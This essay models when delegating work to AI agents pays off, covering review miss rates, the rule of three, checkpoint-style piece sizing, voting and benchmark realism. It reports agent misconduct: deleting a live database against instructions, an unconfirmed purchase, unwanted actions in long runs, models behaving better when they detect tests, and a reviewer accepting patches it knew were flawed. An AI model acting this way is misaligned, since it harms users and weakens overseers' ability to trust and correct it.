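Miss rates vary widely between tools that do the same job. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put 65 known defects, such as a wrong sign or a confusion of degrees with radians, into scientific software. Automatic tests stopped some of them, and 47 reached an AI reviewer. The reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47, depending on the model used, so it missed between 2% and 34%.

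The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most good work. Depending on the model, the review rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. False alarms also raise the break-even point, because the person redoes by hand a task the agent had already done correctly. If the check wrongly rejects a share *a* of good results, the first rule becomes *S* > (*b* + *v*)/((1 − *a*)*t*). At 40 out of 69, the threshold for the four-hour task rises from 19% to 45%, even if the check catches every defect.

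Reviewers can't catch violations of rules they don't know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment with functions that were wrong only by the conventions of their field. One divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the industry counts actual days, and another used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two dates. AI review caught between 0% and 100% of these faults, depending on whether the rule could be guessed from the code. In all five reviews of the interest-rate function, the reviewer raised an irrelevant point about sorting and declared the method correct. The experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but not knowing the rule is a plausible explanation for the misses, and it applies to people too. An engineer who has never worked in insurance would probably approve the 365-day version.

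An AI reviewer can also notice a defect and still accept the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku model, in one of its settings, accepted 28 wrong patches and had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. The model may have judged that the request didn't require the behaviour in question. A person who reads the comments would have a chance to catch these 16 mistakes, which a system that uses only the verdict would miss.

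All three experiments tested AI reviewers, and people will miss different kinds of mistakes. Still, the results suggest that a single miss rate for "review" is meaningless, and that a person should try to estimate *m* for the kind of mistake that would do serious harm. One way is to plant a few such mistakes and count how many the check catches.

A person could also save review time if the agent's own confidence showed which results needed a closer look. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using one benchmark of general-assistant questions and one of simulated customer service. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded. But confidence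 was not a dependable guide to which results were wrong. On the customer-service tasks, newer models' confidence was better at separating good results from bad ones, but on the general-assistant tasks there was little improvement, and some of the latest models did worse. A person can use calibrated confidence to estimate how many results will fail, but to skip reviews safely she also needs to know which ones.

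### Harm that redoing the task does not repair

An agent can also do damage on the way to a correct result. It may delete data, spend money or change an unrelated system. Redoing the task doesn't undo this damage, and a reviewer who looks only at the finished product may miss it. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases that made the news in 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

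Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it handles faults and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks a constraint and how much harm results. They average the first three into one score and leave safety out, because an agent that is harmless 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would get an excellent average.

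In the customer-service tests, the newest models broke far fewer constraints than older ones, and most violations were minor. The most common was a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations, such as disclosing someone's data, were rare. A language model judged the violations. The cleaned-up benchmark has only 26 tasks, each run five times, so it would probably miss a harm that occurs once in a thousand tasks. Rabanser and colleagues argue that even rare serious violations can rule out an agent for high-stakes work.

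GDPval gives a rough idea of how often a bad result would be dangerous as well as useless. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is at most about 2% of all tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their speedups leave out the harm from such mistakes. GPT-5 saved the expert 44 minutes per task on average, so if reviewers missed a fifth of the catastrophic results, losing about 200 hours to each missed result would cancel the saving.

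Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model kept trying when earlier models would have given up, and it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of the whole run and then restored limited access. Each step of a long run can look acceptable even when the steps together do something nobody would have approved, so checking individual actions and checking the final result can both miss the harm.

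To include such harm in the break-even rule, let *q* be the chance that a task causes it and *L* the loss in hours. The task is then worth handing over only if the average loss *qL* is smaller than the time that delegation otherwise saves. Suppose the engineer catches every wrong result on the four-hour task and the agent succeeds 84% of the time, which saves her about 2.6 hours. If the chance of harm is one in a thousand, a loss of 2,600 hours, or a little over a year of one person's work, is enough to make the task not worth handing over. Losing a company's customer records could plausibly cause a loss that large.

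The engineer can learn almost nothing about *q* from how often the agent succeeds. An agent that completes half its tasks may never touch anything it shouldn't, while one that completes 99% may do so by working around every obstacle. What the agent can access while working matters more than the size of the task. A ten-minute task that requires permission to delete the live database has the same *L* as a two-day migration but saves far less time, so the chance of harm must be much lower for the task to be worth handing over.

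Averages are also the wrong guide when a loss would be ruinous. If losing its records would put a company out of business, the time saved on a thousand other tasks can't make up for it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that no gain elsewhere can offset a violation. Taken literally, that would rule out almost all delegation, because the chance of harm is never zero, and people doing the work by hand sometimes delete databases too. A more workable rule limits the chance of a catastrophic loss and uses averages only for tasks within that limit.

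Rabanser and colleagues also think an agent should have to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. In their view, coding assistants spread quickly despite their mistakes because a person approves the output before it takes effect. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant when a person approves its work, but they would not accept it where its output is final.

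### How little a clean record proves

An engineer who has delegated a hundred tasks without an accident may conclude that accidents are very rare. The most she can conclude follows from a short calculation. If each run causes harm with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still gives a clean record at least a 5% chance satisfies

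(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the chance of harm is below about 3%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the runs causes harm, she needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no further harm.

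At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers were opening about 44 pull requests a month in the spring of 2026. At one delegated task per pull request, a single developer would need more than five years to collect 3,000 runs. A hundred developers could do it in three weeks if they recorded every harmful action, but few teams record those that leave no trace in the result. The agent would also change over five years. Anthropic released three major models for its coding agent in the last eight months of the study, two or three months apart. A developer who restarts the count with each model gets to about 110 runs, enough to estimate that the chance of harm is below 2.7%.

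The runs must also be independent, and they often aren't. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found no errors in 178 claims made by an AI code-review system. The rule of three would put the system's error rate below 1.7%, and Kwon's own calculation gives about 2.1%. Kwon doesn't treat even the higher figure as an upper limit, because the claims came from only eight cases and claims about the same case tend to be right or wrong together. The same is true of an agent's repeated runs of one task.

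Test conditions may also differ from real use. A thousand migrations of a practice database are poor evidence about a live one, because an agent with no access to real records can't damage them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that AI systems can usually tell when someone is testing them and behave better then. METR's researchers are considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but aren't sure they are feasible. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only in use, which is a reason to take the problem seriously.

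Other industries face far stricter targets. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Demonstrating that by the rule of three would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 300,000 years of flying. Because engineers in such fields can't rely on a clean record alone, they also analyse how each part could fail, require critical software to behave the same way every time and limit the damage any one failure can do. The first two methods are hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list its errors in advance and its output varies from run to run, but limiting the damage is as easy for an agent as for any other machine.

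By the rule of three, the chance of harm after *n* clean runs could still be as high as 3/*n*, so a cautious limit on the damage an agent could do is *n*/3 times what each task saves. With 300 clean runs and 2.6 hours saved per task, the limit is 260 hours. The engineer can stay under it by giving the agent a copy of the database, keeping a backup that the agent can't reach, or running the deletion step herself. Each of these takes perhaps an hour, and none requires her to know how often the agent goes wrong.

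## Dividing a long job into checked pieces

An engineer can use the break-even rule to decide whether to hand over a single piece of work. If the job takes several weeks, she also has to decide where to divide it. Longer pieces require fewer briefs and checks but put more work at risk, and she can use a simple model to find the length that balances these two effects.

### The best length of a piece

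Suppose she cuts the job into pieces that would each take a human *L* hours, and checks the agent's result on each piece. If the result is wrong, the agent goes back to the last accepted state and tries again until a result passes. Assume for now that her check catches every wrong result, that attempts are independent, and that the hazard rate is a constant λ, as in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (λ is 0.69 divided by the half-life). Each attempt then succeeds with probability e^(−λ*L*), so a piece takes e^(λ*L*) attempts on average.

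Every attempt costs *c* hours for the brief and for the part of the check that is the same for any piece. It also costs *a* hours for each hour of human time in the piece, which covers the agent's running cost and the reviewing that grows with the size of the result. The cost of one hour of progress is therefore

e^(λ*L*) × (*c*/*L* + *a*).

As pieces get longer, the fixed cost spreads over more hours but the number of attempts rises. The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when λ*aL*² + λ*cL* = *c*. The solution is

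*L* = (*c*/2*a*) × (√(1 + 4*a*/(λ*c*)) − 1).

If *a* is zero, so that only briefs and checks cost anything, the best length is 1/λ, or about 1.4 half-lives. An attempt of that length succeeds only 37% of the time, which is tolerable because a failure only requires another brief and check. If *a* is large compared with λ*c*, most of the cost is lost work, and the best length is roughly √(*c*/(λ*a*)).

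The table shows the cost for an agent with an eight-hour half-life when the brief and check take half an hour.

| Length of a piece | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Cost per hour of progress, *a* = 0 | Cost per hour of progress, *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 33 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 2 hours | 84% | 18 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 4 hours | 71% | 11 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 8 hours | 50% | 7.5 minutes | 19.5 minutes |
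| 16 hours | 25% | 7.5 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 24 hours | 13% | 10 minutes | 58 minutes |

The best length is 11.5 hours if *a* is zero and 5.5 hours if *a* is 0.1. The engineer doesn't need to hit it exactly, because if *a* is 0.1, any length between four and eight hours keeps the total within 6% of the minimum. At 24 hours the agent saves her almost nothing.

The best length depends heavily on *a*. In the GDPval tests, review took 27% as long as the work itself. If all of that review time grew with the length of the piece, *a* would be at least 0.27 and the best length would fall to under four hours.

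Doubling the half-life to 16 hours doubles the best length to 23 hours if *a* is zero. If *a* is 0.1, the best length only rises from 5.5 hours to 8.5, and it doesn't reach 11 hours until the half-life is about 24. The best length can grow more slowly than the horizon because a longer piece puts more work at risk and takes longer to review. It would grow as fast as the horizon only if *a* fell at the same rate as λ.

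Better briefs and faster checks can save as much as a better agent. Cutting the half hour per piece to 15 minutes saves exactly as much as doubling the half-life, because λ and *c* affect the best achievable result only through their product. At 15 minutes, the best piece length falls to 4.3 hours, so an engineer who hands over smaller pieces than she did last year may be using her agent better.

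### Checkpoints in computing

Computer engineers faced a similar problem with programs that run for days. Such a program regularly saves copies of its state, called checkpoints, so that after a crash it can restart from the last one. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young showed that the interval that wastes the least time is about √(2*c*/λ), where *c* is the time to save a copy and 1/λ is the average time between failures. His example was an IBM installation where a job failed every 14.7 hours on average and saving took 15 seconds, for which the formula gives a checkpoint every 21 minutes.

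Young assumed that operators notice a failure at once, so a crash wastes half an interval on average. An agent that has gone wrong usually keeps working until somebody checks, which wastes the whole piece. Some computer errors also go unnoticed, such as a flipped bit in memory that corrupts a result without stopping the program. For these errors, *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues) gives a best interval of √(*c*/λ), where *c* now includes the time to verify the result before saving it. This is the approximate formula for lost work with *a* equal to 1, because an hour of repeated computing is a loss of one hour. An agent's repeated hour is a much smaller loss to the engineer, so her pieces can be longer. At *a* = 0.1 the approximation makes them about three times as long.

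Young's formula also fails when saving a copy takes nearly as long as the average time between failures. Daly (2006) gives a more accurate formula in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*. If saving takes at least twice the average time between failures, the best interval equals that average time, 1/λ. This is also the best length of a piece when only the effort of briefs and checks counts. In both cases the fixed overhead is so high that it is worth risking long stretches of work.

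An error may also go unnoticed for several pieces. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, proved that the delay in detecting errors doesn't change the best interval between copies as long as the computer keeps every earlier copy, because each error adds the same delay whatever the interval. If it keeps only a few, the last good one may already be gone. They calculated this risk for a ten-day run on a large machine that kept three copies. When copies could be saved ten times faster, the best interval fell from about 100 minutes to under 35. But three copies then covered a shorter period, and the risk of having to restart from the beginning rose from one in 2,600 to one in two. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, likewise conclude that when errors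 take very long to detect, the best interval is at least as long as the delay. The engineer can avoid the problem by keeping every accepted version of her conversion program and data, which takes her little effort.

Quick checks inside a piece also help. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues consider a computer that verifies its work at one third and two thirds of the interval as well as at the end. An error then wastes two thirds of an interval on average instead of all of it, and the extra checks are worthwhile if each takes no more than a third as long as saving a copy. Automatic tests can catch an agent's errors early in the same way. If a test fails two hours into a six-hour piece, the agent can go back before the engineer starts a review.

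### When another attempt doesn't help

The model assumes that a failed piece has the same chance of success on the next attempt, which METR's repeated runs contradict. Suppose an agent can always do a third of its eight-hour pieces, can never do another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, which is roughly GPT-5's record on tasks near its horizon. The first attempt succeeds 50% of the time. A second attempt after a failure succeeds 17% of the time, and a third after two failures 10%, because most of the unfinished pieces are ones the agent can never do.

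By the break-even rule, another attempt saves time over doing the piece by hand only if its chance of success is above *c*/*L* + *a*. For an eight-hour piece, with *c* at half an hour and *a* at 0.1, the threshold is 16%. The engineer would break even on one retry and lose time on a second, so after the first retry she would do better to rewrite the brief, split the piece or do it herself.

Differences between pieces also change the best length. With METR's logistic curve, the average number of attempts appears to be 1 + (*L*/*h*)^β, where *h* is the 50% horizon. If β is 1 or less and *a* is zero, the cost per hour of progress keeps falling as the piece gets longer, so there is no best length, and the engineer should apparently hand over the whole job, however long, and let the agent try until it succeeds. If *a* is positive, a best length exists, and for β = 1 it is √(*ch*/*a*).

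The absurd advice comes from assuming that every attempt at a piece has the average chance of success, even after earlier attempts have failed. Zhao showed that a curve with a β of 1 can come from a mixture of easy and hard pieces, each with a constant hazard rate. If it does, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − *L*/*h*), not 1 + *L*/*h*. For four-hour pieces and an eight-hour horizon, that is two attempts instead of one and a half. For eight-hour pieces the average is infinite, because an engineer who never gave up would retry a few very hard pieces an enormous number of times. The best length is then half the horizon when *a* is zero, and shorter when it isn't.

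The table compares the best lengths under these assumptions, with *c* at half an hour throughout.

| Assumption | 8-hour horizon, *a* = 0 | 8-hour horizon, *a* = 0.1 | 16-hour horizon, *a* = 0 | 16-hour horizon, *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate, all pieces alike | 11.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 23 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Logistic, β = 1, independent retries | no best length | 6.3 hours | no best length | 8.9 hours |
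| Logistic, β = 0.8, independent retries | no best length | 7.7 hours | no best length | 10.2 hours |
| Logistic, β = 1, some pieces harder than others | 4 hours | 3.1 hours | 8 hours | 5.2 hours |

The second and fourth rows use the same success curve, yet the best piece in the fourth is about half as long even when *a* is 0.1. For an engineer who gives up after a retry or two, the best length would fall between the two. In all four rows, when *a* is 0.1, doubling the horizon lengthens the best piece by much less than a factor of two.

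Experiments with agents that return to a saved state give mixed evidence on retries. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working environment. When its designers compared it with letting GPT-5.4 carry on, 69 runs succeeded only with the system and six only without it. Going back evidently helps some runs that would otherwise have stayed on a wrong path, but the runs repeat the same tasks, so they are not independent evidence.

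Extra help on a retry may add little. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a plain retry with various repairs, after returning runs with detected errors to a saved state. Sending the arithmetic to a calculator did not clearly beat a plain retry (p = 0.17), and hints that contained the correct total worked no better than hints that only located the mistake. The sample was small, but the results suggest that some of the improvement attributed to repairs comes from trying again.

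A retry can't succeed if the saved state already contains the cause of the failure. If the engineer's brief misdescribes a field, for example, every retry from that brief starts with the same mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore includes instructions to rule out any copy that still contains the cause and to prefer the latest copy without it. Because the original error tends to come early in a failed run, the latest good copy often holds little of the work.

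Retrying also works only if the failed attempt had no lasting effects. An agent may send a payment and lose the connection before the confirmation arrives. If it then sends the payment again, the customer pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis that demonstrated double payments and unauthorised forwarding of email in agent frameworks that restore saved states. They propose that the agent check with the outside service what happened before it acts again. They also note that the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others, so returning every doubtful run to an earlier state can do harm.

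### What an imperfect check lets through

So far the engineer's check has caught every wrong result. Suppose instead that it passes every right result and also a share *m* of the wrong ones. If *S* is the agent's success rate on a piece, an accepted piece is right with probability

*S*/(*S* + *m*(1 − *S*)).

If an agent gets 80% of pieces right and the check misses 10% of the wrong ones, 97.6% of accepted pieces are right. In a job of 20 such pieces, all 20 are right only 61% of the time.

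Shorter pieces barely reduce the number of undetected errors if the miss rate stays the same. Each piece is more likely to be right, but the job has more of them. The engineer has about an *m*λ*L* chance of accepting a wrong result on a short piece. A job of *W* hours has *W*/*L* pieces, so she can expect about *m*λ*W* undetected errors however short the pieces are.

If an agent with an eight-hour half-life does an 80-hour job in pieces, and the check on each piece misses 10% of wrong results, the whole job comes out right 39% of the time with eight-hour pieces, 44% with four-hour pieces and 49% with one-hour pieces. No piece length gets it above 50%, because the check can raise the agent's effective half-life at most tenfold, to 80 hours. At an *a* of 0.1, the one-hour pieces cost twice as much per hour of progress as the four-hour ones.

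Improving the check helps much more. If the miss rate falls to 5%, the job with four-hour pieces comes out right 66% of the time. The engineer might lower the miss rate that far by adding a second check of a different kind. If automatic tests miss 20% of errors and her own review misses 10% of those, only 2% get through, and the job comes out right 85% of the time. This assumes that an error the tests miss is no harder for her to spot than any other, which is optimistic, since the tests and her review may be based on the same misunderstanding of the brief.

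Shorter pieces do help if they are easier to check. If the engineer misses only 2% of the errors in a one-hour piece, because she can read all of it, the 80-hour job comes out right 87% of the time. Shorter pieces also help if they limit how far a missed error spreads. Suppose she misses a wrong date format in one table. If each piece starts from the original records, the error affects only that table. If each piece copies the one before, the same error also affects all the later tables.

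Even a weak check can be worth running if it is quick. In the computing literature, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that checks that miss some errors are still useful, although the best places for them are no longer evenly spaced. Finding the best combination of checks is computationally hard, but choosing the ones with the most accuracy for the time they take works well in practice. An engineer could follow the same rule by starting with quick tests, such as whether the old and new databases hold the same number of customers.

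### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a job into over a million pieces. The job was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models of 2025 could solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and almost always failed with more.

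Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. Their system, MAKER, collected several answers for each move and accepted the first to lead all others by three votes. It discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

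The voting is a version of an old problem about gamblers. If one answer is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The model's error rate on short answers was around one in a thousand. At that rate, taking a single answer per move has practically no chance of getting through a million moves. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer jobs would need only a few more votes per move.

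Giving each copy more moves makes voting much more expensive, because entire sequences of moves have to match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with the same error rate and a 95% target for the whole job, having each copy make 1,000 moves nearly doubles the cost, and having each make 10,000 raises it more than ten-thousandfold. In the piece-size model, *c* is close to zero because a vote uses a few cheap calls to an AI model and nobody's time, so the best piece is as small as possible. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each move would need about 8,700 hours.

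Voting worked because the copies seldom made the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. Some moves were still harder for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers and those longer than about 700 tokens reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. The long answers were wrong around 10% of the time, but they were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate.

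Copies of one model often agree on wrong answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes this to shared training, the wording of the question and agents influencing one another. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three voters whose correctness has a correlation of ρ are equivalent to only 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, so three agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to one and a half. In its experiments, letting the agents debate made the problem worse, since they agreed more often on the same wrong answer. If the customer database has a field called "date" that could mean either the order date or the delivery date, three copies of an agent may well all make the same wrong guess.

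The Towers of Hanoi is also an unusually easy job to divide. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every request because they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. They knew in advance where each step began and ended, every step was of the same kind, and a few lines held everything the next copy needed. Any two correct answers were identical, so the researchers could count votes by simply comparing answers. The database migration differs in almost every respect. Two correct conversion programs rarely match word for word, and the decision about what a field means is made once and affects everything after it.

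A theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), presents MAKER's success as an example of its general principle that small steps combined with cross-checks can keep errors near zero however long the chain. The theory fits MAKER only loosely, because it assumes local checks are never wrong, while a vote is only very likely to be right. It also doesn't cover agents that persuade one another, because their messages can be confident but mistaken.

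Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may be impossible to divide into such steps, or that the right division may be too hard to find. They tried a first extension in which some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two and others voted on the proposals. They call the results promising for multiplying large numbers, where the steps are again short and exact.

### How often to look, and what cutting costs

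An engineer can also add checks within a piece instead of dividing the job further. *Cadence* (2026) tested how often to check agents that fix software bugs. At fixed intervals, a language model read the problem and the agent's recent steps, then added advice to the agent's context. On runs that were in serious trouble, the share of bugs fixed fell from 24% with checks every three steps to 14% with checks every 15. On runs that were going well, less frequent checks worked better, because frequent advice interrupted an agent that didn't need it.

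No single interval suits both kinds of run, and nobody knows at the start which kind a run will be. Advice that depends on how the run is going avoids this problem. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* can let an agent continue but schedule the next review sooner if something looks doubtful. An engineer can do much the same with an unfamiliar kind of piece by reviewing the first hour's work early, then lengthening the gaps between reviews if she finds nothing wrong. Because she is responding to what she sees, she doesn't need the hazard rate to fall as the piece goes on.

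AI models do the checking in both systems and can read a run in seconds. For a person who has to recall the job before judging it, *c* is much higher, so the best interval between checks is longer. No one seems to have measured how much longer by varying how often people review an agent's work.

There is also little measurement of how long it takes to divide a job and combine the results. The piece-size model includes the brief and the check for each piece, but it leaves out the planning and assumes that pieces that are right separately will work together. That assumption is weakest where one piece depends on many others. Suppose an engineer needed five minutes to check that each pair of pieces fits together. An 80-hour job in eight-hour pieces has 45 pairs, which would take under four hours to check. In four-hour pieces it has 190 pairs and would take about 16 hours. In one-hour pieces it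 has 3,160 pairs and would take over 260 hours, more than three times as long as the job itself.

Real jobs are rarely that tangled, since most pieces touch only a few others. But the example shows why where a job is cut can matter more than how long the pieces are. The engineer who migrates customer records would do well to cut between groups of tables that share no fields, even if some pieces take three hours and others eight. By the cost table, either length is within about 15% of the best for an agent with an eight-hour half-life, so she loses little by basing the cuts on the structure of the data.

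## Test tasks compared with real work

The break-even rule and the formula for the best piece length both depend on an agent's horizon, and almost every published horizon comes from test tasks. Most of the differences between test tasks and real jobs make the real jobs harder, so an engineer who takes a horizon straight from METR's chart will probably give the agent pieces that are too long.

### What test tasks leave out

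Lee observed in Understanding AI in April 2026 that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while work in a company often involves other people and shifting goals. METR's original paper lists five "systematic differences" between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin built on in his January 2026 criticism. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgements. Agents never have to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require them to conserve a limited resource. Very few penalize a single mistake, partly because METR wanted to keep down the cost of timing people. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

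Migrating customer records differs from a test task in several ways. No program can score the agent's guess about what an unclear field means, and the one person who knows may be in another department. Other software keeps writing to the old database while the agent works, the server can handle only a limited number of queries during office hours, and a deleted table may be impossible to recover.

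Witkin gives the most weight to a result from METR's original paper. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into two halves by how many features of messy, realistic work each had, and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main finding, since the messier half is closer to what software engineers do.

That 30% is an average over tasks of many lengths, so it depends on how many long tasks the messier half contains. The drop of about eight percentage points per messy feature is a better guide, because it comes from comparing tasks that take people equally long. If these drops add up, an agent that passes 80% of tasks of a given length would pass about 56% of equally long tasks with three more messy features.

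Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of its first suite, have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that remembers a solution can pass without the skill the task is meant to measure.

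When METR excluded its public tasks, most models' time horizons changed only slightly, except for Claude Opus 4.6's. This suggests that the effect is modest for most models, though they may have seen some of the remaining tasks in another form.

Another objection is that METR paid the people it timed by the hour, so those who worked slowly earned more, and that there were only about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid bonuses that encouraged speed. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $50 an hour received $100 for succeeding and another $200 for being the fastest, while each extra hour earned $50. But a person who did not expect to be the fastest had little reason to hurry. If many people dawdled, the human times are too long and so are the horizons.

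METR itself described the five differences and does not claim that its tasks are realistic. Its index of informal research, *Notes*, lists Kwa's note of 22 January 2026 as a reply to misinterpretations of the time horizon. The dispute is mostly about how much to conclude from the chart. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to both the suite's coverage and its 50% standard. He points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks take a day or two at most, while a software engineer may oversee a project for months or years.

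Agents can sometimes notice that a test is artificial. Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability, according to a November 2026 entry in the same index. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. An agent that recognises a practice database as fake may treat it differently from a live one.

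### Work that passes the tests and still gets rejected

Automatic scoring also passes work that people would reject. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, scores an agent's patch by running the project's tests. In March 2026 METR reported that the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would reject roughly half of the recent agents' patches that passed these tests.

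METR's conclusion applies only to agents that work without further prompting or human feedback. Human contributors usually get comments on a first attempt and revise it, and agents could probably fix some of their rejected patches the same way. Still, if maintainers rejected half of the patches that pass the tests at every task length, an agent with perfect test scores would get only half of its work accepted and would have no 80% horizon.

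When a result passes the tests but isn't usable, the time an engineer loses depends on whether she can correct it or has to redo it. Suppose she hands over a four-hour task, spends 45 minutes on briefing and review, and gets a result that passes the tests 80% of the time. If every passing result were usable and she redid the others by hand, the task would take her about an hour and a half on average. If half of the passing results needed an hour of corrections, it would take just under two hours. If she had to redo that half by hand instead, it would take more than three hours, and delegation would save her less than an hour.

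### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released on 6 September 2026, gives the most detailed published figures on how agents do with real tasks. It covers the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

The analysis includes only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine, and the chart of monthly success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These precautions are sensible, but they favour work that ends in a clear result, such as a program that runs or crashes. The outcome of a task like choosing which idea to pursue is much harder to determine. So the figures from real work probably share some of the tests' bias towards tasks that are easy to check.

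In the last six months of the data, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A six-hour task with one intervention halfway through amounts to two three-hour pieces, so the delegation size was often well below the length of the task.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take an expert several days. A system could meet this description even if it often failed or needed correcting, so its success rate could be much lower than the word "intern" may suggest.

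In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration*, which estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite this large improvement, agents still failed on most tasks in both groups.

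Success varied much more with the kind of work than with its length. The rates in the table come from OpenAI's report. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) includes two of them, for technical questions and for building environments.

| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
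| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates for broader categories between August and October, which were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. The best and worst kinds of task in the table are 54 percentage points apart, while the two length groups in October were 11 points apart. An engineer can therefore learn more from how often agents succeed at her kind of task than from how long the task takes.

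This variation also makes the trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed 39% of the time if a quarter of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the success rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

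The September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift. Researchers' use of agents grew in every kind of work between January and August, but OpenAI singled out the increases in technical help and run monitoring as notable, and those two kinds have the highest success rates in the table. But researchers may also have given agents harder work of each kind as the agents improved, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. We can't tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

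OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Some of the work that the classifier marks as successful may also resemble the patches that maintainers reject. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. Researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

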